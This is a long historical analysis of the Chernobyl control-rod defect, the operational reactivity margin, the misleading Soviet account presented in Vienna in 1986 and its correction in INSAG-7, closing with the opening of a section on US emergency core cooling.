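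Investigators later calculated an ORM of 6 to 8 just before the accident. The proposed rule, taken alone, would have permitted an even lower one. The minimum of 15 would presumably have stayed in force, and limiting the number of fully withdrawn rods would have helped somewhat by reducing the number of water columns. Still, NIKIET probably had not recognized that a safe shutdown depended on the ORM, since it is hard to believe that anyone who had would have written the rule this way.

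Half a metre was also too little, because a fully withdrawn rod had 1.25 m of water below its displacer, and lowering it by 0.5 m still left 0.75 m to push out. After the accident, Soviet officials ordered a much stricter version. Stations had to reset the upper limit switches so that every rod except the short ones stayed 1.2 m inside the core, which left about 5 cm of water. Officials also doubled the minimum ORM to 30. Neither measure required new rods, and officials announced both less than a month and a half after the explosion. An adequate stopgap was therefore available in 1984, though it would have wasted neutrons and so used more fuel.

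### Why nobody adopted the fixes

The 150-rod limit was one of several proposals, some of them much older than the tests:

| Proposal | How it would have helped | What happened before the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Add a separate, faster emergency system (Kurchatov Institute, 1976) | Stops the reaction before boiling adds much reactivity | Not built |
| Drive the short rods in from below on an emergency signal (NIKIET, 1977) | Puts absorber where the displacers strengthen the reaction | Not done at most units, including Chernobyl 4 |
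| Cut the displacers off the automatic rods | Leaves no graphite to push the water out | Done on operating units, according to Cherkashov |
| Limit fully withdrawn rods to 150 | Reduces the number of water columns | Never entered the procedures |
| Lengthen the link between absorber and displacer | Moves the lower water column out of the core | Not done |
| Use rods without displacers, in channels cooled by a film of water | Leaves no column of water to push out | Not done |
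| Reduce the height of the core to 6 m | Removes the effect with the existing rods and saves uranium | Not done |

The automatic rods are an exception to the IAEA's statement that the Chief Design Engineer made no design changes. The IAEA's own description of the reactor mentions twelve automatic rods without displacers. NIKIET evidently could alter a rod when measurements clearly showed the effect and the change was simple.

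Otherwise, the record more often shows what happened than why. The IAEA's advisory group thought that there was "apparently" a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never arise, and that people then forgot the matter. Cherkashov's letter makes this explanation plausible.

The division of authority made forgetting easy. According to the Shteynberg commission, a plant could not make an important change without clearance from NIKIET, the Kurchatov Institute, Gidroproekt and the regulator. Of these, only the regulator was accountable for the decisions it forced on the plant. In his letter, Cherkashov told Brukhanov what NIKIET intended to do but did not order him to do anything. Soyuzatomenergo, a production group under the power ministry, issued the operating procedures for Chernobyl's third and fourth units in 1984, the year of the letter, without the new limit. The government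 commission that investigated the accident faulted the ministry for not pressing the designers to improve the reactor, according to the Chernobyl nuclear power plant's own history, *Reasons and scale of the accident*.

Soviet engineers were also in the habit of relying on correct operating instructions for safety, which a Kurchatov Institute physicist attributed in 1990 to years of running military reactors without accidents. The Shteynberg commission found an example in a system that guarded against low water in the steam drums, the vessels that separate steam from water. The designers refused to let the system change its own trip setting in an emergency, because the water level also fell when other emergency systems were at work, and the automatic change would then have caused a complete shutdown. Instead, they told operators to change the setting by hand when an alarm sounded. Engineers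 who thought like this would naturally regard a rule about withdrawing rods as a sufficient answer to a defect in the rods, but nobody put even that rule into force.

### What the operating procedures said about the margin

According to Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer for operations, the minimum ORM was introduced after the 1975 accident at Leningrad. Before the accident, the Leningrad staff had run their reactor with an ORM well below 15. Afterward, a weapons ministry commission recommended new work on the void effect and the emergency system. The Shteynberg commission inferred from these recommendations that the ministry's commission blamed the reactor's design. The official explanation, however, was a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel, so operators at other stations received the new limit without being told the reason for it.

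They supplied a reason of their own. An RBMK core is so large that power tends to drift from one region to another, and operators need some rods partway in to even it out. Dyatlov (1991), in *How it was*, writes that Chernobyl and the other RBMK stations understood the limit in this way, and that no RBMK document mentioned any danger to the emergency shutdown. Dyatlov was in charge on the night of the accident and served four years in prison for it, so he had every motive to say this. But the procedures themselves bear him out:

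- At full power the ORM had to be at least 26 to 30 rods. The chief engineer could authorise operation below 26, and at 15 the operators had to shut down immediately.
- The list of important parameters to control at every power level included reactivity but not the ORM.
- The section on planned shutdowns had no requirement to monitor the ORM. It told operators to reduce the power and then use either the automatic controls or the emergency stop button.
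- If the ORM fell to 15 during a restart and kept falling, operators had to drop all the rods.

With a very low ORM, dropping the rods was the action most likely to set off a surge. The last instruction makes sense only if the sole problem is a shortage of rods for steering the reactor.

The designers do not seem to have considered 15 rods a safety limit either. In early 1983 NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute approved a safety report for Chernobyl's planned third stage. It allowed operation below 26 rods for up to three days with the chief engineer's permission, and set the absolute minimum at 10.

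The calculations made after the accident for margins of 30, 15 and 7 rods show what was missing from all of these documents. When an operator presses the stop button, the rods start moving down at 0.4 m per second.

The researchers represented an ORM of 30 as about 100 rods lowered to 1.4 m. At that depth, the displacers have already pushed out the water below them, and the absorbers are well inside the core, where they catch many more neutrons when lowered even slightly. Reactivity therefore falls sharply as soon as the rods start moving further in.

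With an operational reactivity margin (ORM) of 15, more control rods have water beneath them. The rods travel 2.4 m in the first six seconds, but reactivity rises at the bottom of the core and offsets much of the fall at the top, so the total drops by less than 1β. In a core with used fuel, turning all the water to steam could add about 5β. By a rough estimate, boiling away a fifth of the water in those six seconds could therefore cancel the drop from the rods.

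With an operational reactivity margin (ORM) of 7, nearly all the rods start from the top. For the first eight seconds, as they travel 3.2 m, the rods add more reactivity than they remove. If the reactor is still intact after that, the shutdown begins to work.

The legal minimum was already poor, and the ORM was also a crude measure because it counted absorber without regard to its position. Thirty rods fully inserted and all the others fully withdrawn would give the same figure as 100 rods at 1.4 m, but would leave about 145 water columns at the bottom of the core. The IAEA criticised the staff's belief that any arrangement of rods was safe as long as the total was above 15, but nothing in the procedures would have corrected that belief.

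Operators could not monitor the ORM continuously, as they could the power. The computer that calculated it was about 50 m from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result, according to the trade magazine *Nuclear Engineering International* (NEI). Dyatlov puts the time at about five minutes, but says the result was useless when conditions were changing.

A crew could reach the dangerous region while following the rules. The Shteynberg commission described a reactor at full power with an ORM of 26, which was allowed. A fault elsewhere in the plant could make the automatic system cut the power to 200 or 300 MW thermal, and the procedures set no limit on how long the reactor could stay there. After about an hour, xenon could have lowered the ORM below 15. Any shutdown after that, automatic or manual, might have caused an accident like Chernobyl's.

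### The night of 26 April 1986

Before shutting the fourth reactor down for maintenance, the staff planned to test a safety measure for a loss of outside power. They wanted to see whether a turbine still spinning after its steam was cut off could power the cooling pumps until diesel generators took over.

They began reducing power at 01:06 on 25 April, with an ORM of 31. That afternoon the regional grid controller asked them to wait, and the reactor stayed at half power until 23:10. At 00:28 on 26 April, while the operator was switching between control systems, the power collapsed from about 500 MW of heat to 30 MW or less. The crew withdrew rods to bring it back, against a growing load of xenon. By 01:03 they had it steady at 200 MW, far below the 700 MW planned for the test, and decided to go ahead. (How many of the crew's actions broke rules became a dispute of its own.)

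Changes in the ORM over the next twenty minutes are central to judging the operators. Karpan, who had helped the Shteynberg commission, reconstructs them in *Ответы на возникшие вопросы* ("Answers to the questions that arose"), using testimony from the trial. Dyatlov recalled asking the reactor operator, Leonid Toptunov, for the figure at around one o'clock and hearing 18 or 19. Yuri Tregub, a supervisor who had stayed on from the previous shift, testified that the last value he saw was 19.5. A computer operator said he had taken a printout to the control room by about 01:10.

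Xenon alone would then have lowered the ORM by about one rod before the test, leaving at least 15 by Karpan's estimate. But at 01:03 and 01:07 the crew switched on two more pumps, as the test programme required. The extra flow left less steam and more water in the core. The water absorbed more neutrons, and offsetting this took the equivalent of 2.5 rods. Another operator raised the flow of cooler feedwater from about 250 to 1,200 tonnes an hour to restore the falling water level in the steam drums. This condensed more steam and took another 5.5 rods. Karpan puts the resulting ORM at 7 rods or less.

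The plant computer stored the reactor's condition on magnetic tape at 01:22:30, but nobody calculated the ORM from it until after the accident. Investigators who used the tape got an ORM of 8. The Abagyan group got 6 to 8 using the actual power distribution, but only 1.9 using the computer program's standard distribution. A printout that night might therefore have been badly wrong, but it would still have been alarming.

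The test began at 01:23:04, when the crew shut off steam to the turbine. The Shteynberg commission found no increase in reactor power over the next half minute and nothing that required intervention. At 01:23:40 Toptunov pressed the emergency stop button, but the commission could not establish why. According to Chernobyl NPP, this was the normal way to end the test, and he did it on the shift supervisor's order with no alarm sounding. That account would fit the instructions for a planned shutdown.

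Three seconds later, instruments signalled that the power was too high and rising too fast. At nine seconds they registered rising pressure around the core, a sign that fuel channels had burst. According to later calculations, with an ORM of 7 the rods would only just have begun to reduce reactivity. Toptunov's log records severe shocks and rods that stopped before they reached the bottom.

The crew's knowledge, as far as the evidence allows, was as follows:

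| Fact | Position of the people in the control room |
|---|---|
| The ORM must not fall below 15 | They knew the rule, and took it to be about evening out the power |
| The ORM was above 15 at about 01:00 | They knew, from the computer |
| It then fell to about 7 | They could have suspected it from the rods they were withdrawing, but had no reliable figure in time |
| At low power, extra heat could speed up the reaction | They had a measured power coefficient, but it was negative and came from tests near full power |
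| Fully withdrawn rods could add reactivity | The plant's director had been sent the letter, but most sources agree that operators were not told |
| At an ORM of 7 the stop button would add reactivity for eight seconds | They could not have known, because the calculation came after the accident |

The fifth row is the most painful, because Chernobyl's own fourth reactor had shown the effect during its start-up. Specialists at the station had probably taken part in those measurements or at least seen the results. If so, the information was not passed between offices on the same site, a failure that would not have required any action by a ministry in Moscow.

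Dyatlov accepts that his staff made a mistake in overlooking the ORM's fall below 15, but he denies that they treated the ORM lightly, since poorly distributed power could also cause a serious accident. The IAEA's advisory group was harsher, holding that any responsible operating staff should know instinctively not to run a reactor with almost every rod out, because none can then act quickly. That is fair as a general principle, but the Shteynberg commission pointed out that other Soviet reactors, such as the pressurised-water type, could safely run with their manual rods fully withdrawn, so experience with those reactors would not necessarily have taught operators the danger.

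A proper warning might have helped even at the last minute. Karpan thinks that lowering a few partly inserted rods, or raising some of the short ones from below, could in principle have started a safe shutdown before anyone pressed the emergency shutdown button, but an operator would have had to know to avoid the button. The Shteynberg commission suspected that no emergency shutdown after 00:30 could have spared the core, although it wanted further studies to confirm this. If it was right, calling off the test and pressing the button at 01:00 would not have spared the core either.

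### Concealment or failure to grasp the danger?

Chernobyl NPP accuses the designers of negligence and overconfidence, and also calls it "incontestable" that safety details "consciously weren't communicated to the personnel". But in the same account, it says the managers of every RBMK station knew the results of the institutes' discussions, which weakens the charge of deliberate concealment about the control rods. If operators did not hear of those results, at least part of the blame lies inside the power stations.

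The Shteynberg commission contradicted itself about how much the designers understood, and at one point wrote that they had "realized the full extent of the danger" of a low ORM. It treated officials' quick announcement of remedies after the accident as evidence of awareness. But several of those remedies were years old, and Cherkashov had proposed some of them for what he considered a minor problem. The existing remedies show that the designers knew of the defect, but not that they expected it to destroy a reactor.

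NIKIET's conduct before the accident suggests a failure to grasp the danger more than an attempt to hide it. The institute sent the measurements to the stations, which it would hardly have done if it were trying to conceal the effect. It also proposed a limit compatible with an ORM of 3 and approved a minimum of 10, both unlikely if it had understood the effect. Even Dyatlov, who had more reason than anyone to accuse the designers, writes that they knew but "did not have a clear notion". He thought their inaction would make no sense otherwise.

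This does not excuse them, because the Kurchatov Institute had named a dangerous state and asked for an analysis to look for others. According to the plant, the two institutes discussed the effect and its consequences, so NIKIET probably knew of the concern when Cherkashov wrote his calmer letter. The analysis would have been difficult because good three-dimensional models were not yet available, but that was a reason to keep more rods in the core until it was done, as the Kurchatov Institute had recommended.

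The evidence of deliberate concealment is stronger for the Leningrad accident. The authorities kept its real causes from the people running other RBMKs, and Brukhanov's staff were told that a badly made pipe was to blame. This secrecy probably made the 1984 letter less useful, because a director who knew that a reactor with a low ORM had already suffered a serious accident might have been alarmed by a note about fully withdrawn rods.

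## The 1986 Vienna account and its correction in INSAG-7

In August 1986, four months after the accident, Soviet experts told an international meeting in Vienna that Chernobyl's operators had caused it by breaking a series of rules. The IAEA's safety advisory group accepted most of that account in its first report, INSAG-1, and corrected it six years later in INSAG-7. The Vienna account is a clearer case of concealment than the designers' conduct before the accident, when it is hard to separate what they hid from what they failed to understand. By the time of the meeting, Soviet institutes had worked out that inserting the control rods could increase the reactor's power, and the government had heard about it.

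### What Soviet leaders knew by July 1986

Shteynberg told Nuclear Engineering International that in May and June 1986 the Kurchatov Institute considered 13 possible explanations for the explosion and kept only one, which was that the descending rods had added reactivity and boiling had added more. His commission found that by early June, reports to the government's commission of inquiry had identified some of the design's defects and breaches of the safety rules.

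Boris Shcherbina, a deputy head of the Soviet government, led that inquiry. According to the working record of the Politburo (1986), the Communist Party's ruling committee, he told its members on 3 July that the void coefficient was twice what the designers had projected. He also said that the rods could increase the coefficient as they began to enter the core. His second point was muddled, since the rods can add reactivity whether or not water boils, but it was still a warning about the shutdown system. A group of experts had told the inquiry that an international inspection would leave the RBMK "ostracized".

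Shcherbina nevertheless called the operators' mistakes the key cause and said the design flaws explained why the accident grew so large. He put the main responsibility on the plant's management and the Ministry of Power, and less on the weapons ministry and its institutes. Savranskaya, who published the record in English, stresses in *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2020) that the leadership knew by then that the design was at fault. That is right, but the leadership had also heard that the design mattered less than the operators' mistakes.

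The weapons ministry rejected even that. Its first deputy minister, A. G. Meshkov, repeated that the reactor was safe if staff followed the rules, and Gorbachev accused him of trying to conceal obvious facts. Valery Legasov of the Kurchatov Institute, who would lead the delegation to Vienna, told the meeting that people had known of the RBMK's "weak spot" for 15 years, but did not say which weakness he meant.

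When questioned, Chernobyl's director, Brukhanov, said that his staff had considered the emergency stop button very reliable and that he had not known why the rules required at least 15 rods. He was on the mailing list for NIKIET's 1984 letter about the rods, but he did not mention it. Perhaps he thought that admitting he had received a warning would make his position worse. It seems at least as likely that the letter was so reassuring that it made no impression on him.

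The meeting also touched on what to tell foreigners. In *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl*, Chernyaev (1986) recorded the power minister, Mayorets, pointing out that foreign publications had already modelled the accident and asking whether the country was now supposed to "present lies to the IAEA". Gorbachev said that secrecy would harm the country and that it should inform the IAEA honestly. Chernyaev was an aide to Gorbachev, and the notes come from the archive of Gorbachev's foundation, so they may flatter Gorbachev, but the official record also shows him attacking the nuclear ministries.

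Neither document contains an order to leave the rods out of the Vienna account, but the official record is available only in excerpts, so an order may exist elsewhere. Shteynberg assumed that the weapons ministry's managers had persuaded the government to withhold the true causes in the hope of saving the industry's reputation. This is plausible, but he presented it as a guess, and he misremembered the Politburo as having mainly blamed the designers. The delegation may not have needed an order, because Shcherbina had already blamed the operators first and the public statement that followed did the same. The Press (1986), a New Zealand newspaper, headlined its 21 July report *'Gross breaches' caused accident*.

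### How the Soviet account became INSAG-1

The reviewers had very little time to read a long report. Stello (1986), executive director of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, wrote in a memo to the commission, *Soviet Report on the Chernobyl Accident*, that the Soviet government had issued the report in Russian on 15 August. He expected the IAEA's English translation at the end of the following week, just before the meeting opened on 25 August. An American government reprint, FBIS's *USSR State Committee Report on Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant Accident* (1986), runs to 370 pages with its annexes.

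Legasov and his 28-member delegation presented the Soviet account to 500 experts from more than 50 countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won't Scrap Atomic Energy Plans*. The advisory group then wrote INSAG-1, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), between 30 August and 5 September, with several of the Soviet experts available to help. The group acknowledged in the report that it had derived the main body from the delegation's "excellent descriptions".

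INSAG had no way to check much of what the Soviet delegation told it. The Soviet explanation rested on a computer model that had been adjusted to fit sparse and inaccurate plant data. The delegation accused the operators of breaking rules, but INSAG lacked the evidence to judge whether those rules suited the reactor. INSAG-7 admits that the group found the explanation plausible and "made no attempt to generate alternative scenarios", although it knew that others were possible. The group had, however, warned in 1986 that it would be surprised if its report proved correct in every detail.

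The delegation was also open about a good deal, conceding that the RBMK could have a positive void coefficient. In the Los Angeles Times's *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, experts who had read the report in advance said that human error was the overriding cause but that the design had made the reactor hard to manage. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why the Chernobyl reactor failed* even put "major design deficiencies" ahead of human error. In December, Physics Today's *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (1986) still called the Soviet report "very frank". Admitting such a damaging flaw probably made the rest of the account easier to believe.

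The delegation was much less open about the rods. In the FBIS reprint, the Soviet experts wrote that the low ORM had made the emergency protection "ineffective", but not that pressing the button could add reactivity. They also wrote that the power had begun to rise before anyone pressed it, which made pressing it look like a rescue attempt that came too late. INSAG-1 repeated this sequence. The Shteynberg commission later found no rise in power before the button was pressed.

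The Soviet report did hint at the fault in its section on remedies, which stated that stations would keep every rod at least 1.2 m inside the core to stop the chain reaction from strengthening near the bottom as the rods moved down. A reactor physicist could have worked out the positive scram effect from that sentence. But the delegation left the fault out of the section on causes, where the reviewers would have looked for it.

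The best evidence that somebody chose this wording comes from the Kurchatov Institute. The official account gave the prime cause as an "extremely improbable combination" of violations by the staff. The Shteynberg commission found almost the same sentence in an institute report approved after the Vienna one, but that version added that deficiencies in the design of the reactor and its control rods had emerged during the violations. The institute's report also called it "fairly obvious" that only the explanation involving the rods' displacers fitted the data. The institute had already reached that conclusion by June, before the Vienna meeting, and according to Shteynberg it was also responsible for preparing the report Legasov gave there.

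### The charges against the operators

The Soviet report included a table of the staff's "most dangerous violations", with the harm that each had supposedly done:

| Alleged violation | Harm, according to the Soviet experts |
|---|---|
| ORM far below the permitted value | Emergency protection became ineffective |
| Power well below the level in the test programme | Reactor became hard to control |
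| All eight main pumps connected, some above their permitted flow | Cooling water came close to boiling |
| Shutdown signal from the loss of both turbines blocked | Reactor could not shut down automatically |
| Signals from water level and steam pressure in the steam drums blocked | Protection based on heat was lost |
| Emergency core cooling switched off | Staff could not limit the accident's scale |

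In the week after the meeting, Soviet experts said orally that the rules forbade continuous operation below 700 MW of heat. INSAG-1 gave this claim some prominence. By 1992 the IAEA's advisory group had learned that the design, the regulations and the operating instructions contained no such ban. The rule seems to date from after the accident. On 3 July 1986, Shcherbina had told the Politburo that "now" a regulation required operators to shut down if the power fell to 700 MW. About two months later, Soviet experts presented it as a rule the operators had broken.

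Dyatlov, who drew up the test programme, explained the figure in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (1995). He had expected to check the main safety valves during the same shutdown, and the check needed a lot of steam. When the power collapsed, he decided that 200 MW was enough for the turbine test. INSAG-1 had attributed the collapse to operator error, but the advisory group later withdrew this too, after reports that the control system had malfunctioned.

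The Soviet experts also misstated the minimum ORM. They wrote that the rules did not allow fewer than 30 rods, and INSAG-1 repeated the figure. Before the accident, the rules required a shutdown at 15 rods, the figure Shcherbina gave the Politburo. Officials introduced the 30-rod minimum afterwards.

The operators had switched off the emergency core cooling system, which floods the core if a large pipe breaks. Shcherbina called this categorically forbidden, but the chief engineer could authorise it and had done so as a step in the test. No pipe broke before the explosion, so the system could not have prevented it. The advisory group still objected that the system had stayed off for about eleven hours, mostly while the reactor was held at half power with no test under way.

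The charge about the turbines proved even weaker. The staff had blocked a signal that would have shut the reactor down when the second turbine stopped, and the advisory group wrote in INSAG-1 that this signal "would have saved the reactor". But the operating procedures required staff to block it at low power. More importantly, the signal would have inserted the same faulty rods as the emergency button, only 36 seconds earlier. In INSAG-7 the group accepted that the signal might have destroyed the reactor sooner.

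Investigators also found that the operators had not disabled the protection against low water in the steam drums. The protection had two trip settings, and the crew had failed to switch from one to the other by hand. This was a technical violation, but the protection at the lower level kept working. The Shteynberg commission did not blame the staff for blocking the steam pressure signal.

No document forbade running all eight pumps, and the test programme required it, although the flow through some of them exceeded the limits. The advisory group still suspected that the high flow had left the water entering the core close to boiling, and that slowing pumps might have helped start the surge. Dyatlov disputed this, writing that at 200 MW boiling began near the top of the core, and that the flow fell by only 10% in the 36 seconds before the shutdown, a drop the automatic controls could handle.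 He had an obvious interest, but the Afrikantov design bureau also calculated, for Shteynberg's commission, that the pumps had run steadily until the surge began.

The advisory group upheld the charge about the ORM but changed the reason for it. It now considered the low margin much more dangerous, because this increased the void coefficient and left the rods in positions where they were "not only ineffective but also destructive". It dated the violation to 01:00, earlier than Karpan's reconstruction from trial testimony, and noted another lasting several hours on 25 April. According to Shcherbina, the margin that morning was 13 rods. The group thought the operator probably did not know the value during the critical part of the test, whereas the Soviet experts had written that he saw it on a printout and carried on.

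INSAG-7 also upheld the criticism of the improvised test. When the crew could not reach 700 MW, they changed the plan on the spot, with the reactor in a very different condition from the one the plan had assumed. Dyatlov replied that 200 MW was an ordinary permitted power level. That answers a charge of breaking a rule, but INSAG's criticism was that people running an experiment on a reactor should stop when the plan fails and have somebody review the new one. This seems the fairest of the surviving criticisms, though it would be stronger if the documents available to a reviewer had mentioned the danger.

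### How the rod fault came to light

Western analysts found the gap in the Soviet account by using the delegation's own data. In Vienna the delegation had supplied the rod positions and a power distribution that peaked near the top and bottom of the core. The fuel in those regions was less used, which implied a smaller void effect. When Western analysts put these data into their models in late 1986, some could not reproduce the surge that the Soviet experts had published. They looked for another source of reactivity and found it in the rods. When they added the positive scram effect to the effect of boiling, their models produced a surge of roughly the right severity.

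Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect at another IAEA conference in Vienna, in the autumn of 1987. According to the Shteynberg commission, the Soviet paper on the accident at that conference still confirmed the official version.

The fuller correction came from inside the Soviet regulator. Alexander Yadrikhinsky, one of its inspectors, concluded that the designers had flagrantly violated nuclear safety rules and identified the fault in the rods. In 1989 Shteynberg took the contradictions he and his colleagues had collected to the regulator's chairman, Vadim Malyshev. Malyshev warned him of serious political consequences but agreed to an investigation, and in February 1990 put him in charge of it.

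NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute refused to give the commission the reactor's recorded data, and it could not get the operating logs from them either, but it found both elsewhere. The deputy chairman of the Soviet Supreme Court let the commission's members copy the criminal case evidence, which was so radioactively contaminated that the court kept it in a separate room. They also had access to the tapes from Chernobyl's computer, which technicians had decoded on a similar machine at Smolensk. Georgiy Kopchinsky, an official at the Council of Ministers, could not support the commission openly, but he asked managers of other organisations not to obstruct it.

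Many people in the weapons ministry's institutes helped, including employees of the Kurchatov Institute, and Shteynberg credited the ministry's specialists with most of the important research on the causes. So the refusal came from managers rather than from the people who understood the reactor best. The commission got around the managers because it had a regulator's authority and access to a court's evidence while Soviet politics was opening up. An engineer acting alone would have lacked both the data and the protection. According to Dyatlov, only one person, Volkov, had spoken out, and his superiors quickly removed him with a disability pension.

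Shteynberg was not a neutral investigator, because he had been Chernobyl's chief engineer after the accident, responsible for restarting its surviving reactors. But by 1991 the Abagyan group, which included both design institutes, had confirmed the central technical facts. The IAEA published both reports with INSAG-7 in November 1992, more than six years after the Kurchatov Institute had reached its conclusion. Shteynberg complained that by then the press had lost interest and most of the public remembered the 1986 version.

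### What the quick remedies prove

Officials announced the first remedies less than six weeks after the explosion. The Shteynberg commission took this speed as a sign that the designers had known about the danger all along, but it is weak evidence on its own. Six weeks was long enough for the Kurchatov Institute to sort through its explanations of the accident, and lowering a rod by 1.2 m requires only a switch setting and a drawing of the rod. Engineers who first understood the danger in May could have ordered the change by June.

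Documents from before the accident are better evidence. According to Dyatlov, the commission that studied the 1975 Leningrad accident had asked for a lower void coefficient, new rods and a fast emergency system, and after 1986 the stations got all three. He also wrote that the ministry's scientific council had decided to limit the void effect to 0.5%, or about +1β. In the report to Vienna, Soviet officials wrote that the new fuel and absorbers were meant to limit the effect to 1β. If Dyatlov was right about the earlier decision, officials were promising the IAEA a limit they had already set and then ignored for a decade.

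Dyatlov went further and claimed that managers at the Kurchatov Institute "understood that an explosion threatened". His example is V. Ivanov, an employee who had calculated the true size of the void effect several years before the accident. But Dyatlov also wrote that the managers did not believe Ivanov and never checked his result, so the example does not show that they understood the danger, and it fits stubbornness better than a cover-up.

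The remedies say more about Vienna than about the years before the accident. If undisciplined operators had been the main problem, stricter discipline would have been the main solution. Instead, the authorities rebuilt every RBMK at considerable expense. Besides the new fuel and absorbers, the changes included:

- 24 additional rods for the new fast emergency system, meant to remove more than 2β.
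- Faster insertion of the other rods, in 12 seconds instead of 18.
- A numerical display of the ORM in the control room.
- A two-key procedure for bypassing the emergency protection, and a ban on doing so at power.
- A real lower limit of 700 MW for steady operation.

The Shteynberg commission pointed out that such a programme did not match the official explanation, which blamed only staff errors. Shteynberg had used the same argument with Malyshev in 1989. Readers could notice the mismatch without secret documents, because the Soviet experts had announced some of these measures in the same report that blamed the operators.

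The advisory group still depended on Soviet information when it described the modifications in 1992, and it repeatedly used phrases such as "INSAG has been told". This was more honest than INSAG-1, because readers could see which statements no outsider had verified. Shteynberg gives an example of why that matters. According to its documentation, the modern RBMK can survive the simultaneous rupture of nine fuel channels, but he says no one has confirmed this by experiment.

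### What remained in dispute

The advisory group wrote that INSAG-7 "does not retract INSAG-1", and it changed the earlier conclusions only where it said so. It now gave more weight to the design and to weak regulation, but still considered critical actions by the operators "most ill judged". It called the failure to correct a known fault in the rods "reprehensible" and reserved "most reprehensibly" for the crew's changes to the test.

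The two Soviet annexes also differ on whether the RBMK was safe when operated within the rules. The Shteynberg commission had described how a crew could reach a dangerous state without breaking a rule, but Dyatlov quoted the Abagyan group as writing that the reactor's characteristics had ensured reliable operation "under all regulation conditions". Shteynberg played down the difference, saying that the annexes agreed in substance, and they largely do agree on the physics. But an operator's guilt depends heavily on which account is correct, and the calculations for an ORM of 15, the lowest permitted value, favour the Shteynberg commission.

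Dyatlov thought INSAG-7 was still a case for the prosecution. He complained that it accused people of violating documents that the advisory group had never seen. That was a fair criticism of INSAG-1, and the group conceded much of it, but it was less fair to INSAG-7, which used the two annexes to withdraw several charges. He also objected that INSAG-7 called the rods a probable contributory factor when, in his view, they had caused the explosion outright. He had been in the control room, and said the crew pressed the shutdown button calmly because the work was finished. The Kurchatov Institute's 1986 review supports him on the rods. The advisory group replied that it did not matter which flaw had struck first. That is reasonable when deciding what to repair, but the question mattered a great deal to Dyatlov, who had gone to prison for the accident.

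He had a quantitative argument about the ORM as well. Using published figures, he estimated that a change of 25 rods altered the void effect by 0.5%. The crew had fallen about 7 rods below the limit, which would add:

0.5% × 7 / 25 = 0.14%

The void effect was already 2.5 to 3%, so by this estimate the violation increased it by only about a twentieth. This is good evidence against the suggestion that the operators had made the void coefficient dangerous, but it leaves out the other effect of withdrawing rods. Going from 15 rods to 7 made an already poor shutdown system add reactivity for eight seconds. The advisory group also maintained that withdrawing nearly every rod would have compromised the emergency protection even if the rods had been properly designed.

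The authorities had decided on punishments long before this debate. On 3 July 1986, seven weeks before the Vienna meeting, Gorbachev accused Brukhanov of criminal negligence and proposed expelling him from the party. He also proposed reprimanding and dismissing Yemelyanov, a deputy head of the design institute, and wanted Slavsky, the weapons minister, to be reminded of the scientists' warnings that Slavsky had ignored. Dyatlov, who had suffered burns and a very large dose of radiation, went to prison in December and was released in October 1990 because of his health. When a court tried the plant's staff in 1987, the government's official explanation still put their violations first.

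Dyatlov believed that Legasov and Abagyan had made misleading statements in Vienna because the authorities had no legal basis for blaming the staff. The order of events does not establish that motive, since Shcherbina had ranked the causes before the delegation left. Shteynberg, by contrast, remembered that Abagyan had identified the causes early and had not hidden his view, even in Vienna. If Abagyan did speak up there, his remarks had no visible effect on INSAG-1. The advisory group later wrote that its account would have been different if anyone had revealed the features of the rods.

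### Safety culture

The advisory group coined the term "safety culture" in INSAG-1 for the safety regime that should prevail at a nuclear plant. INSAG-4 (1991) traced that regime to national law, which should establish who is responsible for safety and with what authority. Managers must then pass the right attitudes and habits on to their staff. By 1992 the group attributed the Chernobyl accident to a deficient safety culture throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, operated and regulated reactors.

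This wider meaning was an improvement because it covered every organisation, including the designers who left a known fault in place and the regulators who approved a reactor that broke the rules. In 1986 the phrase was mostly used to criticise the plant. The wider meaning also helps with behaviour that did not contribute to the explosion, such as leaving the emergency cooling off for eleven hours. A regulator who saw that happen at another plant should want to know why nobody was concerned.

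The term "safety culture" makes it possible to keep a charge after its factual basis has gone. In 1986 INSAG treated switching off the emergency core cooling system as a violation. In 1992 it accepted that the chief engineer had authorised this and that it had not affected the accident, but still cited it as evidence of poor safety culture. The operators could refute the charge of a violation by producing the rule, but it is hard to see what document could have refuted a charge of poor safety culture.

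The term "safety culture" spreads responsibility very widely. If every organisation in an industry had a deficient safety culture, a plant worker who did not know about the rods and an institute manager who did can appear to share the same failing. The term also explains poorly what happened in Vienna, where the people who prepared the Soviet account had an institute's finding about the rods and left it out of their explanation of the causes. Their attitudes may have made the omission easier, but responsibility for it depends on more specific facts, such as who had read the finding, who approved the text and who had the authority to restore the finding.

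## The US Atomic Energy Commission and emergency reactor cooling

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) also tried to keep quiet about a possible flaw in its reactors, even though Congress, the courts and a free press could scrutinize it. A 1954 law had made the AEC responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and it also developed nuclear weapons. At the end of 1970, experiments it had funded cast doubt on the emergency cooling systems that every large American reactor needed. Less than six months later, the Washington Post reported the story on its front page.

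The fullest account is Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), which is based on the AEC's internal files. Walker was the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded the AEC as regulator, so he had some reason to be lenient, but he judges the AEC harshly.

### What emergency cooling has to do

In most American reactors, unlike the RBMK, losing the cooling water tends to stop the chain reaction, but the radioactive fragments left by fission keep producing heat as they decay. At shutdown, this decay heat is about 7% of the heat the reactor produced at full power. Oyster Creek, an early large plant in New Jersey, was designed to produce 1,600 MW of heat, so its decay heat would start at about 112 MW. Decay heat falls with time, but without cooling it can melt the core.

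The worst case engineers planned for was a clean break in the largest pipe carrying water to the core. The water is under high pressure, so it rushes out of the break and much of it turns to steam, a stage engineers call the blowdown. The core can overheat in seconds, and the emergency system has to get water back into it while steam is still pouring out.

Emergency cooling must work quickly because of the cladding, the thin zirconium tubes that hold the fuel. Hot zirconium reacts with steam, which produces more heat, releases hydrogen and makes the metal brittle. The tubes can also swell and block the gaps that water flows through. If brittle tubes shatter and the core collapses, pumping in more water may not help, because it can no longer circulate.

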